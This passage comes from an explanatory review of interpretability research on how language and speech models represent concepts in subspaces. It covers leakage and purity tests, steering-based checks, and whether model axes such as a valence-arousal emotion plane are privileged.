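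Some concepts may not fit into a small subspace. In HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues could confine information about speech sounds to a small subspace, but speaker information still leaked out when they tested new speakers. For emotions, the second step of the split test measures the retention and leakage of the valence-arousal plane. Measuring purity could show whether the plane also carries unrelated information, such as the topic of the story.

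These measures concern what a classifier can read, which may differ from what the network uses. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) use steering to judge subspaces for concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. They pick random points in the subspace, move the model's activations towards them and examine the text the model writes. A subspace for animals is exclusive if the text is always about animals, and complete if the text covers the whole range of animals instead of, say, only mammals.

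One study compared ten methods on six concepts in four models. Subspaces with several dimensions worked better than single directions, mostly because they were centred on the concept's average activation and did not pass through zero. PCA on emotion vectors subtracts this average, so a plot of valence and arousal omits a component that may be important for steering. The same test could show whether points from the valence-arousal plane produce the full range of emotions or only a few typical ones. None of the ten methods consistently did better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

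### Are some axes special?

Rotating the axes doesn't change the variance in a plane, but a network might still treat certain axes differently. Some of its operations act on each coordinate separately, which could give individual coordinates their own meaning.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this in 12 models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the best-matching coordinate in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. They then rotated one model's coordinates at random, which keeps all the distances between sentences the same, and repeated the comparison. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. This is a small difference, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The match with human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance also declined after rotation.

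The models' own coordinates are therefore not completely arbitrary, but an optimal rotation would match much better. This doesn't mean a model has a single coordinate for valence. It also doesn't show that valence and arousal are better axes for the emotion plane than Watson and Tellegen's Positive and Negative Affect, because both pairs are combinations of many coordinates.

PCA can't settle that choice either. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), like Hollowell's study of Gemma, found that the second and third components explain nearly equal variance, so which of them matches arousal depends on the words in the analysis.

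When Sun and colleagues steered along the arousal axis, valence hardly changed. If the effects of two pushes simply add up, rotated axes would control rotated scores just as cleanly, once both scores were on comparable scales. The result would then not show that the network itself favours valence and arousal. Showing that would take evidence that depends on the choice of axes, such as a part of the network that responds to valence only above a certain threshold, whatever the arousal.
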